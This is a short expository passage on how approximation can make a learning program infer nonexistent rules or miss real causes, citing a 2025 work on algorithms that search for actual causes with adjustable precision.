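Approximation can also lead a program to infer rules or causes that don't exist, or to miss real ones. The learner in the orchard saved time by considering each norm separately, and adopted many norms that did not exist. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) presents algorithms that look for causes with adjustable precision. If such a search finds a set of facts that makes the outcome depend on someone's action, anyone can check the result. If it stops early without finding one, that person may still have helped to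 cause the outcome.
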